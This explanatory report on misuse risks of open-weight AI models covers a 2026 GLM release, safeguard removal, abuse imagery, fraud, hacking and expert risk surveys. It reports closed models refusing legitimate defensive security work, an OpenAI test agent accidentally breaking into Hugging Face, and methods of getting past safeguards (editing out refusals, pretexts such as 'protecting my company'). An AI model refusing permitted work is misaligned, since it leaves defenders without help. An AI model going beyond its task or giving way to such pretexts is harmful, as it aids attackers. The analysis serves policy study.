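Z.ai said it would use the two weeks for more security checks and stronger safeguards. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions at first to selected partners and verified users. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls this a "trusted access" programme. These precautions were sensible while the model ran only on computers that Z.ai controlled. But the company acknowledged at the time that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

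The outside tests suggest that little of this protection remained in the released model. Irregular tested the official release and met no refusals. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as having no "meaningful safeguards" and say the attacks that worked on it failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers use Irregular's benchmark, so it is not a complete outsider, but it ran different tests and reached a similar result.

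As in CAISI's biology tests, some of the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude may come from filters that a downloaded model doesn't have. Better refusal training would have made GLM-5.3 look better in Anthropic's tests but would have done little to stop a determined attacker.

It is also hard to say which requests a model should refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. It never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent exploit-building or simulated attacks either. Defenders also write exploits, to check that a flaw is real and to decide what to fix first. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse all such work, but that would have made the model much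 less useful to the defenders the company says it wants to help.

The delay still had some value. For two weeks, security partners could use the model to look for software flaws while criminals couldn't download it, and if the partners had found something alarming, Z.ai could have withheld the weights. But two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

### What the lag gives defenders

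UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Until an open-weight model matches a closed model's new hacking ability, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws while its developer restricts what attackers can do with it.

To give defenders time before similar models became widely available, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a selected group of them in April 2026, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available in six to twelve months. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, it took about three months, so the defenders had a little under five months from April.

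Most organisations had less time to prepare than the companies in Project Glasswing. A software company in the project could start looking for flaws in April, but a hospital using its product could only wait for the company's fix and then install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the period when a fix exists but many machines still lack it the "patch gap". They say that a large share of real harm comes from such known flaws. Publishing a fix also increases the risk to anyone slow to install it, because an attacker can study what it changed to find the flaw.

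ExploitBench imitates this situation quite closely, since it gives the model both the flawed software and its patch. At about $17 per task, an attacker could afford to run GLM-5.3 on every important fix as soon as it appears. Many of those attempts would fail, and an exploit that worked against V8 alone would still have to get past the browser's other protections. But organisations that used to install fixes within a month or two can no longer assume that attackers will take as long.

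Japan's institute suggests using the test results to decide which software flaws to fix first. Security staff already rank flaws by technical severity, whether attackers are known to be exploiting them, and estimates of whether they soon will. The institute would add whether an open-weight model has built a working exploit for the flaw. A company would then check whether it uses the affected version and whether outsiders can reach that software. The idea is plausible, but the institute says it hasn't tested whether this leads to better decisions.

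Some security commentators think the lag gets too much attention. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single difficult task holds most criminal groups back, and that their work would change if they could privately run a competent assistant for many ordinary tasks. If so, GLM-5.2 may have made such an assistant available in June, however far it was behind Mythos Preview. A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. But securing those systems takes time, and a longer lag would provide more of it, so the lag matters even if every such model eventually spreads.

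## What is known of misuse in practice

Laboratory tests only measure what a model could help someone do, so researchers rely on child-protection hotlines, security firms, journalists and AI companies to learn what people have actually done. Hotline analysts have counted thousands of AI-generated sexual images of children, and they report that offenders prefer open-weight models. For fraud, hacking and propaganda, the public evidence is mostly single cases and expert impressions, and investigators often can't tell whether an offender used a model or which one it was.

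### Who can see misuse

What the public learns about misuse depends on who can see it. The company that runs a closed model can screen requests and close accounts, but nobody monitors a downloaded model, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support" the development of biological weapons, which is the starting point for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The public knows about this case because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls. If the scientists involved had put the same questions to GLM-5.2 on their own workstations, nobody would have been monitoring them. The lack of similar reports about open-weight models therefore doesn't show whether such use happens. It may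 go unnoticed, or scientists who want the best available answers may well choose closed models instead.

Uneven detection can distort the public record of misuse. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 people misuse closed models in a year and the providers catch half of them. Another 400 misuse open-weight models, and the police or a researcher finds out about one in a hundred. The public record would contain 50 cases involving closed models and four involving open-weight ones. Misuse of closed models would look more than twelve times as common, although four times as many people had misused open-weight ones.

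Company reports also have gaps, because a provider finds only the kinds of abuse it looks for and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic benefits when people see that its monitoring works, although publicity about misuse of Claude can also embarrass the company. The phrase "could support" is also cautious, because it describes requests that might contribute to a weapon, and some legitimate research on dangerous germs involves similar questions.

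Misuse is easier to measure when it produces something that other people can find. Abuse images circulate, and a fake news site has to be public to work. Private advice on malware or pathogens usually leaves nothing for an outsider to count, so the quality of the evidence varies greatly between types of misuse.

### Sexual images

The best figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts may legally view child sexual abuse material to get it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the charity's figures for the first half of 2026. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives figures for reports that contained such material.

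| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse material | 193 | 491 | |
| AI-generated images | | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | |

Analysts found 40% more images in six months than in the whole of 2025, nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate. (The annual figures imply 4,586 images for 2025 instead of 4,512, so the two releases seem to use slightly different counting methods.) The number of videos rose from almost none to thousands within a year. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most serious category in British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

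AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the charity finds. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so fewer than one report in 600 contained realistic AI material. The numbers depend on where analysts look and whether they can recognise a synthetic image. Sometimes they can tell only because they know the child and know that the scene never took place. The real total is certainly higher, because people also share such material through encrypted services and keep it on their own devices, where the charity can't see it.

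None of these counts is broken down by model. The evidence that open-weight models are involved comes from what analysts see in offenders' forums. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for this crime because they run offline and nobody moderates them. Some forums ban members who use cloud-based models, because members worry that a company could trace them. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) uses the same phrase and gives the same reasons, but he is probably repeating the hotlines' view, so the talk adds little independent support.

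More direct evidence comes from a single dark-web forum, where analysts in December 2025 found members offering 202 specialised models. Some of these produced likenesses of known abuse victims or child actors. Offenders can share such models only if they have the underlying weights, so at least these must have come from open-weight models. Images sometimes carry hidden data that identifies the software used to make them, but offenders can delete it. The share of the 6,310 images that came from open-weight models is therefore unknown, though it is probably large.

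The count also leaves out much of the harm. The charity describes a woman in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have since trained models on those photographs and given the models away, so strangers can keep producing new scenes of her abuse. The charity has found no evidence for the argument that synthetic images are a harmless substitute for real ones, and the argument plainly fails when the images depict a real child.

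Victims of faked nude pictures often know who made them. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after classmates and other boys used "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from an ordinary photograph. The authorities identified 11 boys who made or shared the pictures. In South Korea the following year, thousands of such images circulated on Telegram, affecting more than 200 schools, universities and the military. Over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

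British figures suggest that fake sexual images of children are becoming more common. In the first half of 2026, under-18s using a reporting service run by the charity and the helpline Childline believed the image they reported was fake in 420 cases, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that the figure includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

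The published accounts of these cases don't identify the models. The app's operator could run an open-weight model on its own computers without telling anyone, including the schoolboy who uses the app. But open-weight models for this purpose are easy to find. In June 2026, the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools aimed at a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians (cited in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

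### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraud is the usual example of a common misuse, but it is very hard to measure how much of it involves open-weight models. Banks and police forces record how a fraud worked and how much the victim lost, but someone who receives a convincing message from a fake bank can't tell whether a closed model, an altered open-weight model or a person wrote it.

Researchers can only show that people are interested in misusing open-weight models. On one cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes safeguards from open-weight models. The security company Alice found the exchange, and WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, an analyst at the security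 firm Halcyon says that criminals who used to buy illicit chatbots or stolen access to closed models can now download GLM-5.2 and use it to write their phishing emails and fraud scripts.

That explanation also suggests a limit on the added harm. If the criminals were already paying for a working alternative, the open-weight model mainly saves them money and removes the risk of losing access. Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, expects a larger change, in which fine-tuned open-weight models conduct long fake romances or friendships with victims, in fluent local language and with little human supervision, before asking for money. This is plausible because the labour of chatting for weeks now limits how many victims a gang can handle. But it is a forecast, and the case for treating AI fraud as a likely harm rests more on such reasoning than on counted incidents.

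Investigators have identified an open-weight model in at least one influence campaign. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security firm Recorded Future reported that a Russian network had stopped relying on Western AI companies and was running its own uncensored models, based on one of Meta's. The firm counted at least 200 new fake news sites from the network that year.

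The case illustrates how open weights can weaken a closed provider's defences. OpenAI and others ban the accounts of propagandists they detect, but a ban doesn't matter much to a group that has its own model. The case doesn't show that the articles persuaded anyone. A network can publish thousands of pages that hardly anybody reads, so the number of sites measures the network's effort rather than the harm it caused.

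### Malware and break-ins

Attackers already use AI in several parts of their work. Saxe cites reports from the security firm CrowdStrike that attackers used it to write implants (hidden programs that maintain access after a break-in) and the systems that control them. He also cites reports from Google that AI wrote small programs on demand during an operation. These accounts show that such uses exist but don't measure how common they are.

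Criminals were discussing GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release in June 2026. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that members of Russian-language forums had described to each other how easily they got the model to help with hacking. Some had simply told it they were protecting their own company. If such simple excuses work, a hacker gains little except convenience from an altered version of the model.

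Baker said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use weren't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to greatly expand their attacks with AI. He said this two months before GLM-5.3 came out, and a better model can make up for some of the missing skill.

The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them. The agencies may well have seen secret evidence, but their public warning is a judgement and can't be counted as an incident.

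### The supply of altered variants

Altered variants are much easier to count than their uses because people upload them to public sites and label them, but published figures vary. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. An academic study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), examined 8,608 collections of files for such models in October 2025. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) quotes a lower figure from the developer of one removal tool, who counts only models made with that tool.

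| Source | Date | Number | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | October 2025 | 8,608 | Collections of files for models with modified safeguards |
| Casper | November 2025 | about 7,000 | Models that people fine-tuned to lack safeguards |
| WYSU | May 2026 | over 6,000 | Models altered by direct editing |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | over 3,500 | Models made with one removal tool, by its developer's count |
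| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | Models with any of several common tags |

The sources in the table searched for different things, so the lower figures further down are not evidence of a decline. The only like-for-like comparison is in the NPR report. It gives a figure of about 600 directly edited models on Hugging Face in 2024, so that group grew tenfold in roughly two years. The number of uploads also overstates the variety of models, because people often post the same altered model in several sizes or file formats.

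The tool's developer says people have downloaded the models made with it 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 times each. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because a company's server may download the same file every time it restarts, and a whole forum can use one downloaded copy.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative altered models on requests for help with matters such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average. The altered models complied with far more, which is consistent with their labels.

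Much less is known about who uses altered models and for what. Several people on the social network X said they used them to make pornography. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. WYSU rightly describes these as anecdotes. The second might be a real plan or a boast, and the unnamed AI isn't necessarily an altered open-weight model.

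Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or produce malicious code. Most altered variants fall outside this rule, because someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for hacking. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader kept several others on the site, including another altered GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading that version. Other people's models that were marketed for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that one model and not the others.

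Uploaders can easily evade a rule that depends on how they describe their models, because they can change the description and leave the weights as they are. But removing every altered variant would treat many harmless users as suspects. The developer of the removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". An altered model may answer questions the original would refuse, such as a crime novelist's about poison or a security researcher's about malware. Police can use one to simulate a terrorist plot, and companies use them to help catch offenders. The developer also objects to letting a few large companies decide what everyone may ask.

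He is right that an altered model isn't harmful in itself, and the figure of 6,500 altered models is not a count of crimes. His comparison with an answering machine is less convincing. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a government-backed counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries more about the encouragement altered models give users than about the information. He has watched them cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

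How easy the models are to get also matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose 2024 identification of the pattern behind refusals made direct editing possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

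### What the silence after GLM-5.3 can show

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that if capable open-weight models were as dangerous as some people feared, GLM-5.3 should have caused visible trouble. Z.ai had published the model's weights on 28 August, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed since. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected such a release to have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing problem rather than a sudden leap.

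Lambert's argument is worth taking seriously because it checks a fear against what has happened, which few people on either side had done. But 39 days is a short time. Suppose GLM-5.3 led to serious attacks at random moments, an average of *d* days apart. The chance of seeing none in 39 days would be e^(−39/*d*). Victims also need time to notice a break-in, investigate it and tell the public. If that takes 30 days, only attacks from the first nine days could have become public by the time Lambert wrote, and the chance of no reported attacks would be e^(−9/*d*).

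| Average gap between serious attacks | Chance of silence after 39 days if victims disclose at once | Chance of silence if disclosure takes 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 0.4% | 28% |
| 30 days | 27% | 74% |
| One year | 90% | 98% |

If attacks were disclosed immediately, the lack of reports would nearly rule out weekly serious attacks, but it would be very weak evidence against yearly ones, which could still do great damage. If disclosure took a month, even weekly attacks would have had a fair chance of going unseen. Both calculations assume that criminals began using the model the day it was released, but most would have needed time to set it up and learn what it could do.

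A company that discovers a break-in may learn how the intruder got in without learning whether an AI wrote the exploit, or which one. GLM-5.3 could therefore have contributed to several ordinary-looking attacks that autumn without anyone making the connection, but that is no reason to assume it did.

Even if the release of GLM-5.3 in August proved harmless, that would not show that it would have been harmless for criminals to have Mythos Preview in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Project Glasswing had given defenders over four months to find flaws in their software. In April, criminals could have used Mythos Preview against flaws that defenders had not yet found. GLM-5.3 also seems to be weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking in general.

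*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 30 October 2026) reviews what people had predicted. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert had called the warnings a falsifiable prediction. Wiblin's comes fairly close to one, but Anthropic's doesn't, since it gave no date and said only what could happen. A lack of reported harm couldn't refute it, which is a weakness in both the warning and Lambert's test.

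Security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two of them. Researchers had found these two flaws in audits with closed models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of large-scale exploitation. It isn't known whether open-weight models played any role in the attacks.

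At the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals on suspicion that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert was reluctant to draw conclusions from this, because the crypto industry has a long history of thefts. His caution is sensible, and it applies equally to incidents that would support his side.

Technology failures in mid-November affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and raised suspicions about AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the companies and the government had no evidence of a cyberattack. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's failure on hurried work to fix flaws that AI had found. If he is right, AI models that are better at hacking can cause damage without any attacker, by forcing organisations to change their software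 faster than they can test it.

*Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), congressional testimony published by 2 December, used three recent cyber incidents and one outage to illustrate the difficulties facing defenders. Leiserson, who runs a cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions before "the coming storm". Like Lambert in October, he described a system under strain more than one that had collapsed.

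Lambert has mostly kept his view but now says he is nervous about it. He doubts that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry must change how it maintains software, at great expense, though he still thinks people will muddle through. He uses an experiment by Epoch AI to show why a working exploit doesn't automatically lead to harm. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a page and then profit from the files. Criminals have had plenty of practice at both, though, so these steps are less of an obstacle than building an exploit used to be.

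The autumn's events count against the most dramatic forecasts, since GLM-5.3, a freely available model with strong exploit-building skills, did not bring down the internet in its first weeks. But these events are a poor guide to slower or rarer harm, and they cannot show how much the model added to hacking in a year when hackers were already busy.

### Open-weight models in defence

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI researchers were testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some datasets and login credentials. The researchers had allowed the attack by accident. Since nobody intended it, it wasn't adversarial misuse, and the model behind the agent was closed.

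The agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, far too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face gave the logs to a commercially hosted model and asked it to work out what had happened. The model refused on safety grounds, presumably because records of an attack look much like preparations for one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which helped its staff understand the attack and respond. The company also saw an advantage in not having to send stolen credentials and other sensitive data to an outside firm.

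The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes the case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) and concludes that open models make cyber defence easier and therefore increase safety. The case supports the claim about defence, because a defender needed help in an emergency, closed models' safeguards got in the way, and an open-weight model was available at once. It doesn't show that open models increase safety, because that also depends on how much they help attackers, who don't publicise their successes.

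*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a similar experience that Ng's own team had soon afterwards. The team asked two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in a program the team had written. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped possible lines of attack but refused to go beyond a certain point. Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request, and the service proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng adds that several security officers have complained to him about the same problem.

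He is hardly neutral, since he used his own program to run the open-weight models. He also lists no flaws that they found, so the letter is stronger evidence that the models complied than that they were good at the work. Still, the refusals are hard to defend, because the code was public, its owners wanted to fix it, and any attacker could have examined it with the same open-weight models.

Closed providers could remove some of this disadvantage by approving trustworthy defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their most capable hacking models. Advance approval helps a bank with a security department more than a small software project that has never needed such access. It also doesn't help a company that can't send its data to an outside provider, so open weights would keep some of their defensive benefit even if closed models never refused a legitimate request.

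Security firms have begun to see open-weight models as serious tools. Graphistry, which makes software for investigating attacks, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the level of the leading closed models. Even Anthropic, in its critical assessment of GLM-5.3, acknowledges that defenders can benefit from the model, as Fasano and colleagues write.

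In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws in large numbers. He also expects governments to train models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into cyber weapons. A government that did so would have good reason to keep it secret, whereas a company that repels an attack with an open-weight model may be glad to publicise it. In cybersecurity, the public record therefore probably makes defensive uses of open-weight models look more common, relative to hostile ones, than they are.

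## What expert panels and risk frameworks put first

There are no reliable counts of most misuses of open-weight models, and no one can run a real-world test of how much a model would help someone cause a pandemic, so governments and companies also ask experts which risks to put first. AI specialists mostly choose cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Some terrorism specialists give more weight to propaganda and conventional attacks. The main surveys cover AI in general, so they don't show how much harm open weights add.

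### What experts can estimate

Experts can estimate quantities that no experiment measures, like how many people would try to build a weapon if a model made it easier. They can also weigh very different kinds of evidence together, such as a benchmark score, a hotline's case files and a former hacker's account of how gangs work. For attacks that have never happened, there may be little evidence besides expert judgment.

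Those are also the attacks that experts are least able to judge. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts can't list the large-scale harms advanced AI might cause, let alone estimate their probabilities, because many have neither happened nor been imagined. People tend to rely on past experience instead, which the researchers call the Lucretius problem. They propose systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios, then estimating the likelihood and cost of each as an insurance underwriter would. This should produce a longer list of harms and reasoning that others can check, although the probabilities would still be opinions.

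Outsiders can rarely check such opinions against actual results. One exception was the Massachusetts laboratory trial, where forecasters and biosecurity experts had overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. One small trial doesn't discredit expert judgement, but it is a reason to be wary of precise-looking estimates.

### The MIT survey

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 people assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the five years to 2030. They included academics, staff of the British and South Korean safety institutes, and risk managers from financial firms and other large companies. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. According to MIT's business school, the researchers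 published only aggregate results, which gave participants less reason to protect an employer's interests.

For each risk, the experts answered one question, which appears in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*: "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur", assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are. They divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. This works better than separate scores for likelihood and severity, because a risk can be almost certain to do minor harm and also have a small chance of doing terrible harm.

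The researchers then reduced the answers to two figures, which loses some of that advantage. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 points for negligible harm, 30 for minor, 30 for substantial, 15 for severe and 5 for catastrophic. Its likelihood figure is the chance of substantial harm or worse, in this case 50%. For severity, the levels count from 1 to 5, and the researchers take the weighted average:

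> (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

On this scale a catastrophe counts only five times as much as negligible harm, although the study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A risk certain to do substantial harm would score 3.0. A risk with a 40% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of negligible harm would score 2.6 and rank lower on both figures. The severity score is therefore a poor measure of expected harm, and anyone using the survey to set priorities should look at the original points.

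The experts estimated that the five most severe harms would come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Of these, only weapons and cyberattacks are clearly adversarial misuse. Fraud and sexual images, which have the most identifiable victims today, are not in the top five.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changed. They also considered a "pragmatic mitigation" scenario, which MIT Sloan describes as organisations and governments making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10% even then: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The experts apparently doubt that cost-effective measures would be enough to deal with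 weapons and cyberattacks.

The survey puts weapons and cyberattacks in one category, which covers harms from stolen passwords to nerve gas. A government can't use the combined score to decide whether to spend money on patching hospital software or on screening DNA orders. The question also doesn't distinguish open-weight from closed models.

The percentages are hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high. The $100 billion threshold is also low for some risks. It is less than a thousandth of annual world output, so the losses from a modest rise in unemployment could exceed it. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" from inequality and a 10% chance from weapons may therefore describe very different events.

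Averages can also mislead. If 90 of 100 experts gave a catastrophe a 2% chance and the other ten gave it 90%, the average would be 10.8%, which none of them gave. Averaging the whole panel may give a bank's risk manager as much say about engineered viruses as someone who has studied them for years.

According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the study, the surveyed experts thought the most vulnerable sectors across most risks were information, finance and insurance, and national security. They assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. Developers of an open-weight model have to meet most of that responsibility before releasing it.

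### How the wording affects the answers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed the public and did ask about likelihood and severity separately. Respondents used one slider to say how likely major AI-enabled cyberattacks on civilian targets were "in the next decade or two" and another to rate the impact from negligible to catastrophic. They had to decide for themselves whether to picture a typical attack or the worst one imaginable, so two people who agreed about the danger could easily give different answers. Both sliders started at zero, which may have lowered the answers. A separate question on terrorists' AI weapons also mentioned cyberweapons, so the two categories overlapped.

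The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys three groups to see how much the answers depend on who gives them: AI experts, people with strong forecasting records, and the general public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey wave that asked about losses from cybercrime, when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, and a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Researchers will be able to check which group best predicted the first two, but good forecasts of cybercrime losses wouldn't prove that the same people were right about the catastrophe.

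Other experts avoid numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how wars other than those between great powers could increase the danger of catastrophic terrorism. It breaks expected harm into the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity, but rates the changes in words. For example, it gives AI-enabled coordination among terrorists a "realistic possibility" of increasing all three. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 40% to 50%. The rating covers an increase of any size, whether 1% or tenfold, so nobody could use it to decide whether terrorism should come before fraud.

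### Three international assessments

Three large groups of experts assessed AI risks in 2026, and all of them discussed open weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its preliminary report in July. The same month, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a conference in May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

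The UN panel gives the bluntest assessment of control, rating an open-weight developer's ability to reduce misuse as "almost none" and a closed developer's as "maximum but currently insufficient". But it also describes an advantage of open weights that is often missing from American discussions. A country that relies on a foreign open-weight model can keep its data at home, and the developer can't cut off access because nobody can recall the model.

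The panel also cites research in which people fine-tuned even small open-source models to be as persuasive as leading ones. If this is right, defenders can't count on the months of warning they may get with hacking, because the necessary models are already public. But persuading people in an experiment is much easier than changing an election, so the research is better evidence of who could run a campaign than of how much damage it would do.

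Poorer countries may face misuses of AI that researchers haven't studied. The panel notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. In East Africa, for example, a scam might use mobile payments and a local language. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking settings, so a worldwide ranking based on them could put such a scam near the bottom only because nobody had studied it.

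The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and states that powerful open-weight models "are implicated in many misuse incidents". It says that cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, including "nudification", have grown especially fast. Because misuse is so hard to prevent once weights are public, it now treats society's ability to withstand misuse as a separate research field. It also calls managing open-weight misuse "a shared international interest", which is notable because both American and Chinese companies took part.

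The Singapore experts set priorities for research, which can look very different from a ranking of harms. They consider the science of preventing image-based abuse comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are that companies haven't adopted common standards and that people can easily remove safeguards. A government could therefore reasonably put abuse images first for enforcement and much lower for new research. For biological and chemical weapons, the experts still want basic tools, such as better measurements of uplift and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

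The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts malicious use into criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but doesn't rank them. It distinguishes documented harms from uncertain but potentially severe ones. Even for scams, blackmail and intimate images, which are well documented, it found little systematic data on how common or serious the harm is. The report also narrows its scope to risks that arise from the most advanced AI. That makes sense for a safety report, but it may give too little attention to harms people can cause with older models, such as a three-year-old image generator.

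Tse and colleagues cite the same report for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. None of the three groups ranks misuses overall. Their mandates partly explain this, since the UN panel may not prescribe policy and the safety report makes no policy recommendations. A ranking would also have required them to compare very different kinds of harm. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

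### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework to help developers decide whether to release a model's weights. Three of its eight named contributors work at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and sells access to them.

Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and what oversight exists there. The developer of a closed model sets the rules of its service, while an open-weight model may end up in a hospital or on a criminal's laptop.
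- **Threat source** covers whoever or whatever could cause harm, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer.
- **Enabling capability** is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. The most important abilities are the "bottleneck" ones, which largely determine whether an attack can succeed.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it, for instance through digital literacy, better security software or checks on DNA orders.

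A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together exceed what society can absorb.

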